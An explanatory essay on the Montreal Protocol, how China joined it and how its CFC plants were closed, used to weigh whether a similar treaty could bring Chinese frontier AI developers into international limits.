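# Chinese frontier AI developers compared with the Chinese CFC producers of the 1990s

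## The ozone treaty, concentrated industries and late entrants

The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer is a September 1987 treaty under which governments cut, and later ended, the production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), synthetic chemicals used in refrigerators, air conditioners, foams and spray cans. In the stratosphere, CFCs release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the ground from ultraviolet light. About 25 countries joined at the start, and every UN member state has since joined. China joined in 1991, and its CFC plants later closed in return for money.

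As with CFCs, Chinese companies entered the AI industry after it had formed elsewhere. DeepSeek, Alibaba (with its Qwen models) and Moonshot AI compete with American firms, and they have grown while the US government restricted their access to advanced chips. Limits on what AI firms develop or release might achieve little if American firms accepted them and Chinese firms did not. People who want international limits on AI often cite the ozone treaty because it is the best-known case of governments overcoming this problem.

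### How the treaty works

The ozone treaty limits each country's production and consumption of CFCs, which governments can count, rather than emissions from fridges and cans. *International Aspects of Restrictions on Ozone-Depleting Substances* (McDonald, 1989), an early account for the US Department of Energy, explains that less than 2% of CFCs and halons (related bromine chemicals, found mostly in fire extinguishers) escape during manufacture, and that the users who release the rest are too scattered to monitor. Production means tonnes made minus tonnes destroyed, and consumption means production plus imports minus exports, so a country with no CFC plant still has a consumption limit.

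A tonne of one chemical can do more harm than a tonne of another, so each has an ozone-depleting potential (ODP) measured relative to CFC-11. CFC-11 and CFC-12 count as 1, CFC-113 as 0.8 and halon-1301 as 10. A country totals its ODP-weighted tonnes separately for CFCs and halons, and it may shift output within each group as long as the group's total stays under the limit. For instance, a country that makes 10 fewer tonnes of CFC-113 can make 8 more tonnes of CFC-11.

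The treaty's original schedule required members to hold CFC production and consumption at 1986 levels from July 1989, then cut them to 80% of those levels by July 1993 and 50% by July 1998. For halons, it required only a freeze, from 1992. Members later agreed to a full phase-out, with 2010 as the final date for developing countries.

Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol restricts trade between members and non-members in the controlled chemicals and in goods that depend on them, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. Members also agreed to discourage transfers of CFC technology to non-members and loans or subsidies for building CFC plants there. A country that hoped to export appliances therefore risked losing customers and suppliers if it stayed outside the treaty. According to the Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024), this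 threat was a significant incentive to join and comply.

Article 5 let a developing country delay each cut by up to ten years, provided its weighted consumption stayed below 0.3 kilograms per head. A country of one billion people could therefore consume nearly 300,000 weighted tonnes a year and still qualify. That is about the amount of CFC-11 and CFC-12 that the European Community produced or imported in 1981, according to figures in the European Commission's *Annexes to COM(1985)644* (1985).

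The 1987 text only asked rich members to offer subsidies, credits or aid, and McDonald observed two years later that many developing countries were waiting for something more concrete before they joined. A 1990 amendment created the Multilateral Fund, which pays "all agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra costs a developing country bears by complying. For CFC producers, these can include converting a plant, retiring it early, building a new one for a substitute, and higher running costs for a transitional period. Seven members from developing countries and seven from the others decide on grants, and a grant needs a majority on each side, so neither donors nor recipients can dominate. Contributions had reached $5 billion by November 2023. Closing CFC factories took $275 million of that across five countries, according to Seidel, Ye and Andersen (2015) in *Technological Change in the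 Production Sector Under the Montreal Protocol*.

### Who made CFCs, and who makes frontier AI

The chemical industry's own count, the Chemical Manufacturers Association's *1981 World Production and Sales of Fluorocarbons FC-11 and FC-12* (1982), lists twenty reporting companies, one of which, Union Carbide, had stopped production in 1977. The other American companies were DuPont, Allied Chemical, Pennwalt, Kaiser and Essex. Britain had ICI and ISC, West Germany had Hoechst and Kali-Chemie, and France had Ugine Kuhlmann and Chloé Chimie. Montefluos in Italy, Akzo in the Netherlands and four Japanese firms (Asahi Glass, Daikin, Mitsui Fluorochemicals and Showa Denko) made up most of the remainder. Many of the plants in poorer countries, including those in Mexico, Brazil and Venezuela, belonged to subsidiaries or joint ventures of the same firms.

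These companies made about 638,000 of the estimated 759,000 tonnes of CFC-11 and CFC-12 that the world produced in 1981, or 84%. Nearly all the rest was Soviet and East European, and that figure is uncertain because the compilers assumed that Soviet output had kept growing at its 1968–1975 rate of 18% a year. India accounted for about 0.2%. The compilers entered zero for China, but according to a note from the UN's environment programme (UNEP, 1982), China did produce both chemicals and no reasonable estimate of the quantities was available.

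CFC production was still concentrated in 1986. Twenty-two countries had CFC plants, nine of them developing countries, but Seidel and colleagues attribute roughly 95% of world output to the larger plants in developed countries. DuPont, the biggest producer, made 20% to 25% of the world's CFCs according to Rachel's Hazardous Waste News' *DuPont Now Favors Controls on Chemicals Harming Earth's Ozone* (1986), and roughly half of American output according to MIT Technology Review.

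Having few producers made coordination possible but did not guarantee it. Japan, France, Italy, the UK and the Soviet Union all resisted regulation because they were major producers (Jehn 2026). According to *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner 2005), in 1986 DuPont broke up what had been a united corporate front by declaring that it would support an international cap on growth. Within months of the treaty's signing, thirteen producers from around the world were pooling their safety tests on replacement chemicals. Several hundred firms would have found that much harder.

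The AI industry looks similar in its number of companies. A frontier developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available. The main Western ones in late 2026 are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, all American. Their shares of production are harder to give, because AI output is not measured in tonnes. The closest equivalent is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to produce a model, and companies often do not disclose it.

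Another difference is that CFC-12 had to be replaced when it leaked out of a refrigerator, while people everywhere can keep using a single release of an open-weight model at no further cost to its developer. Several of the Chinese developers publish such models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A small share of the industry's spending could therefore have a large effect, whereas a small CFC plant could not.

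### The late-entrant problem

Suppose, with invented quantities, that established producers make 900 units of a harmful chemical each year and a newcomer makes 100. The established producers sign a treaty and halve their output over ten years, to 450. The newcomer stays out and grows by 18% a year, the rate in the old Soviet figures. After ten years it makes 523 units, so the world total has fallen by less than 3%, from 1,000 to 973. A year later the newcomer makes 618 units, and the world total is higher than it was at the start.

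Part of that growth would have happened anyway, as the newcomer's own population bought refrigerators. The treaty causes another part, because cuts elsewhere leave customers looking for a supplier, and a trade ban can stop that part. If half of the newcomer's 423 extra units depended on buyers in member countries and those buyers disappeared, the newcomer would reach only about 312 units and the total about 762, a fall of 24%. To get much below that, the members need the newcomer itself to accept limits. The Multilateral Fund based its payments for CFC plants on lost revenue and early retirement, and on that basis a newcomer with 100 units of capacity is far cheaper to buy out than the same newcomer ten years later.

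Something similar happened before the treaty. The US government banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, after American industry had already begun to switch. Output of CFC-11 and CFC-12 by the reporting companies fell from a peak of 812,522 tonnes in 1974 to under 600,000 in 1982, but by 1987 it was back at 806,476. McDonald attributes this recovery mainly to growth in other countries and other applications. Here the established firms made up the lost output themselves by selling into new markets, but the effect on the total was the same.

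A single outsider may be able to undermine a limit on AI more easily than a limit on CFCs. Damage to the ozone layer depends on total emissions, so an outsider with 5% of output can offset only a small cut by others until it grows. If the worry about AI is that some developer will build or release one particularly dangerous model, total output matters less than the most capable system anywhere, and one outsider at the frontier could be enough to defeat the limit. Other worries, such as the volume of AI-assisted fraud, look more like the CFC case.

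### The ozone model for AI and the main objection

The argument for copying the ozone treaty is that a few companies in a few countries build the most capable AI systems, and governments have authority over those companies. An agreement among a few governments, with inducements and trade pressure for other countries, could therefore cover the whole industry.

Tristan Harris, co-founder of the US non-profit Center for Humane Technology, imagined "a Montreal Protocol for AI" in *The Crisis That United Humanity*, a September 2025 episode of the center's podcast *Your Undivided Attention*. Under it, governments that oversee competing companies would agree on standards and share technical assessments, as the ozone treaty's expert panels did. Harris's co-host Aza Raskin suggested that China might go first. If Beijing concluded that a class of systems was uncontrollable, it could ban them at home,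 including open-source releases, and other governments could follow without fear of falling behind. Raskin said he did not know how believable this was, but that it seemed more believable than the other paths he could see.

The idea predates that episode. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes putting the most advanced AI research into one international body and imposing a global moratorium on unauthorized models, and it cites the move away from CFCs as a precedent. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) credits part of the treaty's success to its clearly defined scope, and recommends a core track of talks on advanced AI alone, among the countries with significant capabilities and the major companies. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Josephine Schwab draws on the treaty's Article 4 to argue that an AI agreement should make it costly to opt out, for example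 through conditions on market access.

After Tom Dlal celebrated the treaty's 37th anniversary on the same forum in September 2024, one commenter called ozone "an exceptionally easy problem to solve", with few plants and easy substitutes. Another answered that AI was just as concentrated, with a handful of frontier labs "all in the same country". That was a fair description of the leaders in 2024, but it is now out of date, and it leaves out the late entrants.

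The most informed sceptic is probably Susan Solomon, an atmospheric scientist who worked in Antarctica on the cause of the ozone hole and was the guest on Harris's podcast. She recalled "maybe a dozen" CFC makers, so she accepts that the industry was concentrated, but she doubts that AI companies have the same motives. CFCs had alternatives and were not profitable enough for chemical companies to fight hard to keep them, whereas AI companies expect to make enormous sums. American consumers had also turned away from spray cans in the 1970s, so US producers were losing sales at home while their European rivals were not. That gave the US companies a reason to want rules for everybody, and AI companies have seen nothing comparable. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that AI moves faster, involves more diverse actors and has more immediate competitive stakes.

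Jehn writes that producers dropped their opposition to controls only after substitutes had been found. Solomon calls it an urban myth that the companies had replacements ready, and the record mostly supports her. The main replacement for CFC-12, HFC-134a, existed only in laboratory quantities when governments signed the treaty in 1987. An expert panel in 1988 expected new compounds to take five to ten years to reach the market, and it named the absence of global controls on CFCs as the biggest obstacle. ICI and DuPont opened the first commercial plants in 1990. Forecasts had put the price at three to eight times that of CFCs, but it ended up at a little over double in real terms.

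Falkner reports that DuPont had spent some $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s and revived the programme in 1986, before the treaty. So the companies had good candidates and a reasonable hope of selling them, even if they had no finished product. Binding limits then made the investment worthwhile. It is unclear what the substitute would be for AI, since a company that stops short of a more capable model has no equivalent product to sell to the same customers.

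The other half of the objection is strategic value. CFCs sold for about $1.50 a kilogram in the 1980s, so the reporting companies' 1987 output of the two main types was worth something like $1.2 billion. Armed forces depended on CFCs too (McDonald lists defence systems as a use), but they could switch to substitutes along with everyone else, and no state expected to gain on a rival by keeping its CFC plants open. The Multilateral Fund could therefore estimate a factory owner's losses and pay roughly that amount. A government that expects frontier AI to decide its standing against another power would be giving up something with no market price, and compensation for a company's lost profits would not cover it.

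## How China came to join the Montreal Protocol, 1986–1991

China sent observers to the ozone talks in 1986, did not sign the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and joined it in June 1991. The fullest account of what happened inside its government is Zhao and Ortolano's 2003 article *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, which relies largely on interviews Jimin Zhao held with Chinese officials from 1997 onwards.

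### The dispute among the ministries

Chinese involvement began in 1984, when Tang Xiaoyan, a professor at Peking University, started to study the effects of ozone loss and how much China might add to it. The research attracted national attention, and Song Jian, head of the State Science and Technology Commission, sent observers to a UNEP meeting on the ozone layer in Rome in May 1986.

The economic ministries then had to work out what they would lose under a treaty, and they disagreed. The Ministry of Chemical Industry feared that imported substitutes would take over its factories' market and force some of them to close. China had only just built most of these factories. The State Planning Commission, which was in charge of national economic plans, thought that China had neither the money nor the technology to replace CFCs and that the treaty would slow growth.

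The Ministry of Light Industry wanted China to join. It supervised the refrigerator makers, which would lose their export markets in member countries under the treaty's trade rules (Article 4) if China stayed outside. The ministry told the planners that giving up CFCs would do no great economic harm as long as substitutes were available. In the late 1980s the main replacement for CFC-12 was not yet on the market, so the ministry's argument depended on somebody supplying China with substitutes at a price it could afford.

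In 1987 the State Council, China's cabinet, asked the National Environmental Protection Agency (NEPA) to coordinate a study of the costs and benefits of signing. Zhao and Ortolano report that the ministries involved were preoccupied with trade. Some officials also believed that China had an international duty to cut its output, and that it could lead other developing countries in getting help from rich ones. The ministries eventually agreed that China would not sign until the treaty guaranteed financial and technical aid to developing countries. Both camps had reason to accept this condition, since aid would meet the planners' main objection, and without it the chemical industry would keep its plants.

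### What China could threaten and what it could lose

China was the largest producer and consumer of ozone-depleting chemicals in the developing world, and its use could grow quickly. But it imported 40% of the CFCs and 10% of the halons it used in 1991, so it could not soon have undercut the established producers by exporting. Its bargaining power came from the production capacity it might build later.

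UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) records a speech by Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP, at the London meeting that June. Tolba told the 60 members that they accounted for over 90% of world production and consumption, but that two of the industrializing countries still outside the treaty held over a third of the world's people. He must have meant China and India. Unless members agreed on incentives for such countries, he said, "there could be no meaningful Protocol".

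Article 4 threatened China's CFC imports as well as its refrigerator trade. Under the version adopted in London, members agreed to stop exporting CFCs to non-members from January 1993. Since members made over 90% of the world's supply, China would have lost nearly all of its foreign suppliers. Its own factories could not have filled the gap quickly, because demand was outrunning their output and imports kept rising in 1992 and 1993. Zhao and Ortolano do not list this risk among the ministries' arguments, so it is an inference from the treaty text and the import figures, but the planners seem unlikely to have missed it.

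The ban on refrigerators was less immediate. Members had until January 1992 to list products containing CFCs, and a ban on importing those products from non-members would follow within a year of the list taking effect. For goods made with CFCs but not containing them, members only had to decide by 1994 whether a ban was feasible. So in 1990, most of the deadlines for trade measures against non-members such as China were still ahead.

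### Negotiating the fund, 1989–1990

Once the ministries had agreed on a position, they sent delegates to seek changes to the treaty while China was still not a member. At the members' first meeting, in Helsinki in May 1989, the Chinese observers offered a proposal entitled "Establish an international fund for protecting the ozone layer", according to Zhao and Ortolano. It also asked rich countries to help poorer ones get the new technologies. UNEP's *Report Of The Parties To The Montreal Protocol* (1989) does not mention China as the source of the idea. It notes that several delegations supported some kind of fund, and that one government offered 600 million Norwegian kroner a year for a climate fund if other industrialized countries did likewise. China's proposal was probably one of several.

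Two other decisions in Helsinki helped China more directly. Members added it to their list of developing countries, which it had to be on to qualify for the later deadlines and, once the fund existed, for money. They also let non-members attend the working group that would design the financing, so China could negotiate the terms of a treaty it had not joined.

The working group first met in Nairobi that August, with 22 member countries and 12 non-members, including China, India and Brazil. UNEP's *Final Report* (1989) describes general agreement that only members should receive support, although one delegation worried that refusing outsiders who wanted to cut CFCs could backfire. Summing up, the chairman said the money was meant to compensate developing countries for the extra costs of switching from CFCs and to give them a reason to join. The group's draft list of costs covered lost investment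 in scrapped plants. It also mentioned lost jobs, which delegates thought difficult to measure, but these were no longer on the list by the following March.

China worked closely with India, which also expected to produce far more CFCs in future. They argued that rich countries had done most of the damage and should pay for most of the repair, and that poor countries needed their own money for more pressing problems such as poverty and disease.

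Nobody had a reliable estimate of what phasing out CFCs would cost. According to UNEP's *Report Of The Second Session Of The Second Meeting* (1990), consultants' estimates for all developing countries started at $1.8 billion over 10 to 18 years. A preliminary study put the cost for India alone at $1.2 billion up to 2010, but most of that would disappear if India could keep using CFCs to refill existing equipment. Critics at the meeting added that the study assumed, perhaps wrongly, that substitutes would waste energy, and that it ignored savings from recycling. China's own study was at an early stage.

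The talks came close to a split in May 1990. One delegation, unnamed in UNEP's *Report Of The Second Session Of The Third Meeting* (1990), wanted the World Bank to pay out of its existing resources, with no additional money from donor governments. Every other delegate who spoke on the issue disagreed. In a joint statement, China and the Group of 77, the main coalition of developing countries, expressed "deep dismay" and called for grants from a fund controlled by the treaty's members, on top of existing aid. The World Bank's representative said the bank could take responsibility for the programme only if it received additional funding.

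In London the following month, members agreed to an interim fund of $160 million for 1991–1993, which they could raise by up to $80 million as more countries joined. Britain likewise offered at least $9 million, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined. One major potential contributor insisted that the fund should not set a precedent for other negotiations, and under the amended treaty the fund is "without prejudice" to arrangements on other environmental problems.

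The $160 million was about 9% of the consultants' lowest estimate, so developing countries that joined on these terms were relying mostly on payments that donors had not yet pledged. But under the amended Article 5, a country that could not meet its limits because money or technology had not arrived could notify the treaty's secretariat, and members could not begin non-compliance proceedings against it until they had met to consider the case. The limits were also several years away. They would start from a country's average consumption in 1995–1997, or from 0.3 kilograms per head if that was lower, so China could join and keep expanding until then.

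At the end of the London meeting, China's delegate said that he would recommend ratification, and India's delegate made a similar promise. After approval by the National People's Congress, China deposited its papers on 14 June 1991, five days before the next meeting of members opened in Nairobi. Tolba told that meeting that, with China in, the fund would have to grow to $200 million, according to UNEP's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1991). The members agreed, as confirmed by a British government answer in Hansard (1991), the record of the UK Parliament. The extra $40 million was not reserved for China, but it roughly indicates how much donors expected China's membership to add to the fund's costs in the first three years. Donors had by then paid in only $12.7 million, so China joined before it could see whether they would pay what they had promised.

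### The participation condition

A government has reason to join a treaty if it expects to be better off inside than outside. Suppose that inside it receives a payment $P$, bears a conversion cost $C$ and gives up something of strategic value $S$, while outside it suffers a trade loss $T$. It benefits from other countries' cuts in either case, so that benefit drops out of the comparison. What remains is $B$, the benefit that it gets only by joining. Joining is then worth $P + B - C - S$ and staying out is worth $-T$. The government should join if the former is at least as large as the latter, which rearranges to:

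$$P + T + B \geq C + S$$

Each term is a total over the life of the treaty, discounted to the present, as the government itself estimates it. For China in 1990 they looked roughly like this:

- **Payment ($P$):** a promise to cover "all agreed incremental costs", with a small first instalment and no certainty about the rest.
- **Trade loss avoided ($T$):** continued access to imported CFCs and to refrigerator markets in member countries. This was probably substantial, and it grew as 1993 approached, but Zhao and Ortolano give no figure for the exports at stake.
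- **Own benefit ($B$):** the ozone that China's own restraint would save over its territory, plus some standing abroad and early contact with new technology. This was probably modest.
- **Conversion cost ($C$):** new plants, dearer substitutes and early closures. Nobody knew the size, and India's estimate shows how far it could move with one assumption.
- **Strategic value given up ($S$):** close to zero. None of the objections that Zhao and Ortolano record concerned defence or a rival power. The chemical ministry's dislike of depending on imported substitutes comes closest.

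Before London, $P$ was zero, and the ministries were in effect arguing about whether $T + B$ exceeded $C$. The Ministry of Light Industry emphasized $T$, while the chemical ministry and the planners emphasized $C$.

China might have refused to sign in those years even if the planners were wrong, because a government that would benefit from joining without payment may still hold out if it thinks others will offer money. The least China needed was $C + S - T - B$. The most donors would rationally have paid was what China's cuts were worth to them, which was a lot because China might otherwise have built many CFC plants. Any payment between those two amounts would have left both sides better off. China's growth prospects raised the maximum, and its dependence on imports lowered the minimum. Its alliance with India presumably helped it get a larger payment within that range.

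If the fund covers every cost of conversion, $P$ equals $C$ and the condition shrinks to $T + B \geq S$. Suppose, with invented numbers, that conversion costs 100, the trade loss avoided is 30 and the own benefit is 10. Full reimbursement then leaves the country 40 better off for joining if $S$ is zero. If joining means giving up something with a strategic value of 50, the country is 10 worse off and should refuse, even though donors have offered to pay all its conversion costs. The fund's list of eligible costs had no entry for strategic value, and for CFCs it did not need one.

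### Money, trade, reputation and science

Zhao and Ortolano call the fund a driving force behind ratification, and Zhao (2002), in *The Multilateral Fund and China's Compliance with the Montreal Protocol*, calls access to it "a major impetus". The timing is consistent with this view. China stayed out for nearly four years while Article 4 was in the treaty, then joined less than a year after members created the fund, which later paid to close China's CFC plants. But the London amendment also extended the trade bans to more chemicals, and the 1993 cut-off was approaching. A government that cared only about trade might have joined at about the same time, so we cannot tell the two motives apart from the dates alone.

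Mexico, Egypt, Kenya and Nigeria had joined by mid-1989, before there was a fund, so not every developing country needed money to join. Perhaps they expected lower costs, or knew that the treaty could work without them and that nobody would pay much for their signatures. India had the same offer as China and made a similar promise in London, but it still attended the June 1991 meeting as a non-member. The offer of money alone therefore can't explain why China joined when it did.

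Reputation probably mattered, though it did not always favour joining. Zhao and Ortolano write that China wanted to look cooperative and to keep a leading voice among developing countries. Before 1990, the second aim was a reason to hold out alongside India. A later dispute suggests that reputation was not enough when a ministry expected high costs. The 1992 Copenhagen Amendment added controls on methyl bromide, a pesticide that Chinese farmers used widely. China had to ratify the amendment to receive further money for replacing the pesticide. Its environment agency pressed for ratification, but the Ministry of Agriculture and the state tobacco monopoly opposed it because they feared a phase-out would harm farming and the tobacco industry. China had still not ratified when Zhao and Ortolano were writing, about a decade later. They describe no ministry with export interests supporting the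 environment agency in this dispute, as one had over refrigerators.

Scientific advice explains why China was in Rome in 1986. It explains much less well why China stayed out of the Protocol in 1987 and joined in 1991, since the leadership knew about Tang's research throughout.

The interviews are weaker evidence than the article's summary suggests. The earliest one cited dates from April 1997, nearly six years after China joined. The article relies on one chemical expert in Shanghai for the chemical ministry's fears and on one Planning Commission official for the commission's objections. It cites only the text of the Protocol's Article 4 for the light industry ministry's trade argument. By 1997 NEPA was managing the fund's money in China, and several ministries had competed for that role, so the interviewees had reason to remember the money. China's public explanation in 1991 mentioned environmental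 protection and financial support but not trade. That omission is weak evidence against the trade motive, since a government has little to gain from announcing that a threat worked.

The most useful evidence is that the ministries made aid a condition of signing before anyone had offered them a fund. This may have been partly a bargaining position, but the chemical ministry and the planners had real objections, which the trade threat had not overcome by 1989. My best guess from this record is that Article 4 made staying out unattractive in the long run and that the money won over the ministries that would bear the costs. If donors had refused to pay in London, the 1993 export ban would have tested whether trade pressure alone could bring China in.

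## How the Chinese CFC plants were closed, 1993–2010

In the six years after it joined the Montreal Protocol, China became the world's largest producer of the ozone-depleting substances it had agreed to give up. By 1997 it made 34% of the world's supply, according to Zhao and Ortolano. Its own use had grown by over 12% a year since 1986, to about 87,600 tonnes, according to the World Bank (2014), which had run the main closure programme in China for the Multilateral Fund.

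China's share rose partly because rich countries stopped making halons in 1994 and CFCs in 1996, but Chinese output was also growing. By 1997 imports met only 5% of China's CFC demand, and Chinese companies had begun selling CFCs and halons abroad, mostly in South-East Asia. Cutting off foreign CFCs would have hurt China in 1993 but would have done little damage by then. The treaty's trade rules therefore put much less pressure on China by the time the treaty's limits began to apply to it, although refrigerator makers still needed foreign customers.

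The growth did not break the treaty, because China's freeze began only in July 1999. Each extra tonne its plants made in 1995–1997 also raised the limit the freeze would set.

### Why grants to single factories failed

To qualify for money from the Multilateral Fund, a government had to write a country programme, a plan for ending its use of the chemicals. The State Council approved China's in January 1993, and the fund's committee approved it two months later. The programme set voluntary targets for 1996, but that year production was 94% above target and consumption was 65% above.

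The fund was then paying factory by factory. A company drew up a proposal to convert or close a line, and one of the fund's four agencies (the World Bank and three UN bodies) supervised the work. The World Bank won approval for three such projects between 1993 and 1995. The Bank later described the method as slow and costly, and said it gave no control over national production or consumption.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten factories make 100 tonnes each and the fund pays two of them to close. Demand grows by 12%, to 1,120 tonnes, and the other eight raise their output by 40% to meet it. Both closures are genuine and the fund has paid for 200 tonnes of cuts, but national output has risen by 120 tonnes.

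Chinese regulations did little to prevent this. By 1997 the government had issued about 30 policies on ozone-depleting substances, but most of them restricted only new enterprises, so established plants could keep expanding. Most were also circulars, the lowest rank of Chinese regulation, with vague wording and no penalties. A 1995 notice on environmental assessments told local officials to simplify the paperwork for projects that were cutting the chemicals, but didn't tell them to refuse new plants that made or used them.

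NEPA, the environment agency that managed the programme, had also left out the local environmental bureaus that normally enforce its rules. NEPA said this kept procedures simple, but some bureaus thought NEPA wanted to control the fund's money. Without the bureaus, NEPA could not check the industrial ministries' consumption figures, which the ministries had a reason to overstate because higher figures could bring larger grants. More than 1,000 small foam makers received no money, and many had never heard of the fund or the requirement to cut CFCs. Foam makers' use of CFCs rose throughout 1991–1997.

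The phase-out went better in refrigerators because their makers had a commercial reason to change. Companies that exported to Europe pressed for an official label for low-CFC models, and the government introduced one in 1993. By July 1998, 27 of China's fewer than 40 refrigerator makers had earned the label, many hoping it would help them sell at home.

Zhao and Ortolano's interviews suggest that money was a problem for the Chinese government too. At the end of 1994 the fund was nearly $10 million short of what it needed for eligible projects, and Chinese officials worried that donors would lose interest once developing countries had joined. Donors also had reason to doubt that China would deliver, because they had paid for individual conversions while China's total kept rising.

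### How a sector plan worked

In 1995 the fund's secretariat proposed paying for whole industries instead, and NEPA took up the idea at once. Under a sector plan, the fund agrees to cover the full extra cost of ending one industry's output and pays a share each year if the country has met that year's target. This gives China a funding commitment lasting several years and lets donors stop paying if the cuts stop.

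The closures began with halons, in 1998, because they do so much damage to the ozone layer per tonne that closing a small amount of capacity would make a large difference. In 1997 China produced 41,210 ODP tonnes of halons and 50,351 of CFCs, according to the World Bank's *CN ODS IV PHASE OUT PRJ*, a summary of the closure project. Halon-1211 has an ODP of 3 and halon-1301 an ODP of 10, so the halon output weighed only about 12,300 tonnes.

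Each plan set a national production ceiling for the year, lower than the year before. The environment agency, renamed the State Environmental Protection Administration (SEPA) in 1998, divided the ceiling among producers as quotas. A plant could sell its quota to another producer or back to the government. If it sold to another producer, production moved but the total stayed under the ceiling. The old grants could not guarantee such a limit.

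SEPA then held an auction for the year's money. Participating producers offered to close some or all of their lines and named a price in yuan per kilogram of ozone-depleting potential (ODP). For instance, a halon-1211 plant that wanted 12 yuan for each kilogram it stopped making would bid 4, because the chemical's ODP is 3. A halon-1301 plant that wanted 30 yuan would bid 3, because that chemical's ODP is 10, and would rank ahead of the first plant. SEPA accepted the lowest bids until the money ran out and paid each winner the price it had asked for.

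Zhao and Ortolano argue that the competition pushed companies to bid close to their true costs, which may be slightly generous. A company that is paid its own bid gains by bidding just under the highest price it thinks SEPA will accept, and that price is easier to guess when the auction takes place every year with fewer sellers. Falling quotas discouraged this, because a plant that held out for more money had less quota to sell the following year.

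The winners had to close or convert their lines, and inspectors had to confirm that the old equipment was gone. Some records were quite detailed. For example, cigarette makers used CFC-11 to puff up tobacco leaf, and UNIDO's *Project Completion Report for Tobacco Sector Plan for CFC-11 Phase-out in China* compares their yearly use with their quotas for 2001–2006. It also includes certificates of dismantling and, for a factory in Guiyang, a notary's deed.

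Outside checks sometimes found problems. In May 2006 UNIDO, the UN's industrial development agency, received a verification report on CFC use by Chinese makers of medical inhalers. UNIDO staff and Chinese officials then visited some of the companies in Wuxi and Shanghai and found figures that did not match the report, so they postponed the plan for the inhaler industry until 2007.

An auction like this needs a common unit for comparing sellers' offers, and the ODP tonne was a good one. An auction of training compute would work less well, because a developer that sold some of its future training would still have the models it had already trained.

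### The agencies that ran it

According to Yang (2024), in *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements*, a National Leading Group for Ozone Layer Protection oversaw the phase-out. The environment agency headed the group, which had members from seventeen ministries and national agencies. A Project Management Office inside the agency, set up in 1992, did the daily work. In 1998 the office formed a team for each industry, with staff from the industrial ministries. By 1999 it had more than 40 employees, half of them temporary, when the whole agency had about 200.

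The office gained equipment, foreign travel and control over grants by running the programme. Even when it became so overloaded that projects slowed down, it preferred not to hand work to other agencies. The payments had therefore given part of the Chinese government its own reason to want the factories closed.

Local bureaus joined in from 1997. They collected data and inspected companies, so that SEPA could compare their figures with those of the ministries.

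The quota system is still in use. According to Yang, a company now needs a quota licence from the environment ministry, SEPA's successor, to produce, import or export a controlled chemical. The ministry also caps total production capacity, typically banning new capacity a couple of years before a treaty freeze begins. The licences limit how many tonnes a company makes, unlike the assessments that Chinese AI services must pass before launch. Yang adds that enforcement depends more on administrative measures than on independent monitoring.

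### What the sector plans achieved

China met its CFC freeze on time in 1999. CFC consumption that year was about 17% below the limit, but production was only slightly below it. Halon production and consumption were both about 44% below their 1995–1997 averages.

Zhao and Ortolano credit the sector plans with much of this, as does Zhao (2005) in *Implementing international environmental treaties in developing countries*. It is hard to be sure for CFCs, because the treaty's freeze took effect in the same year as the CFC plan and local bureaus had started enforcing the rules two years earlier. The halon results are better evidence. China did not have to freeze halons until 2002, yet production began to fall in 1998, the first year of the halon plan. The deadline can't explain such a large fall years in advance, so the money, the quotas and the new enforcement probably do.

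### Who owned the CFC plants, and the 1999 agreement

The Chinese industry was more scattered than the Western one. UNEP's *China Closes Ozone Depleting Chemical Plants* (2007) counts 31 CFC and halon factories that had already closed and six CFC plants still running. Some of these 37 made only halons, so the number of CFC producers was lower. The Western industry's own count for 1981 covered twenty companies worldwide, though several of them ran more than one plant.

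Ownership was mixed. A World Bank official told Zhao in 1997 that there were so many enterprises, some state-owned and some not, under different ministries, that they had been a "management nightmare" for any single agency. The official was describing everyone who made or used the chemicals, including foam and refrigerator companies, so the remark does not show how many CFC plants the state owned.

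According to Seidel and colleagues, the fund's estimates of the cost of closing CFC plants took account of how much of each plant was owned by companies from industrialized countries and how much it exported to those countries. The estimates also allowed for the cost of dismantling the plant, how much of its capacity had been in use, and whether it could make something else.

In 1999 the fund's committee approved $150 million to close all of China's CFC production over ten years. edie, an environmental news service, reported that the project also included training for local environmental bodies. India received $82 million for its CFC producers the following year.

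The $150 million for closing the plants came to about $2,980 for each ODP tonne of yearly output, based on the 50,351 tonnes China made in 1997, or about $2,730 based on UNEP's figure of 55,000 tonnes for the 1998 peak. At the 1980s price of $1.50 a kilogram, that was roughly two years' sales. This seems a reasonable price for plants that the treaty would have closed by 2010 anyway, though the real margin depended on Chinese prices and costs, which may have been well below Western ones.

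China spent $17 million of the money not on closures but on a plant in Xi'an that could make 5,000 tonnes a year of the CFC substitute HFC-134a, using the company's own patents. Excluding that sum lowers the price of closure to about $2,640 per tonne. However, the World Bank's programme later included a separate plan to phase out CFCs and halons faster, and any CFC payments under that plan would raise the price. I would treat $3,000 per tonne as a fair round figure.

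The chemical ministry had earlier objected that China would have to buy CFC substitutes from abroad. The Xi'an plant met that objection and gave China a place in the substitutes business. Indian producers had a harder time. Several tried to license a foreign process for making HFCs but rejected all three options open to them, which were to pay a very high fee, become junior partners in a joint venture or accept limits on their exports. By 2015 developing countries made about half the world's HFC-134a, and China was by far the largest producer among them.

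### The closures of July 2007

On 1 July 2007 China closed five of its last six CFC plants at a ceremony near Shanghai. UNEP put the remaining output at about 550 tonnes a year, for asthma inhalers only, which was 1% of the 1998 peak. The World Bank writes that all six plants closed that day. The UNEP account is probably more accurate, since it was published at the time and gives the purpose of the remaining production. The bank's project summary excludes exempt production from its target of zero, which may be why the bank counts six closures.

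According to Reuters' *China moves to outlaw CFCs* (2007), a SEPA notice also banned CFC production from 1 July, except for use as a raw material, in medical aerosols or for other exempt purposes. Companies had until 15 August to demolish their equipment.

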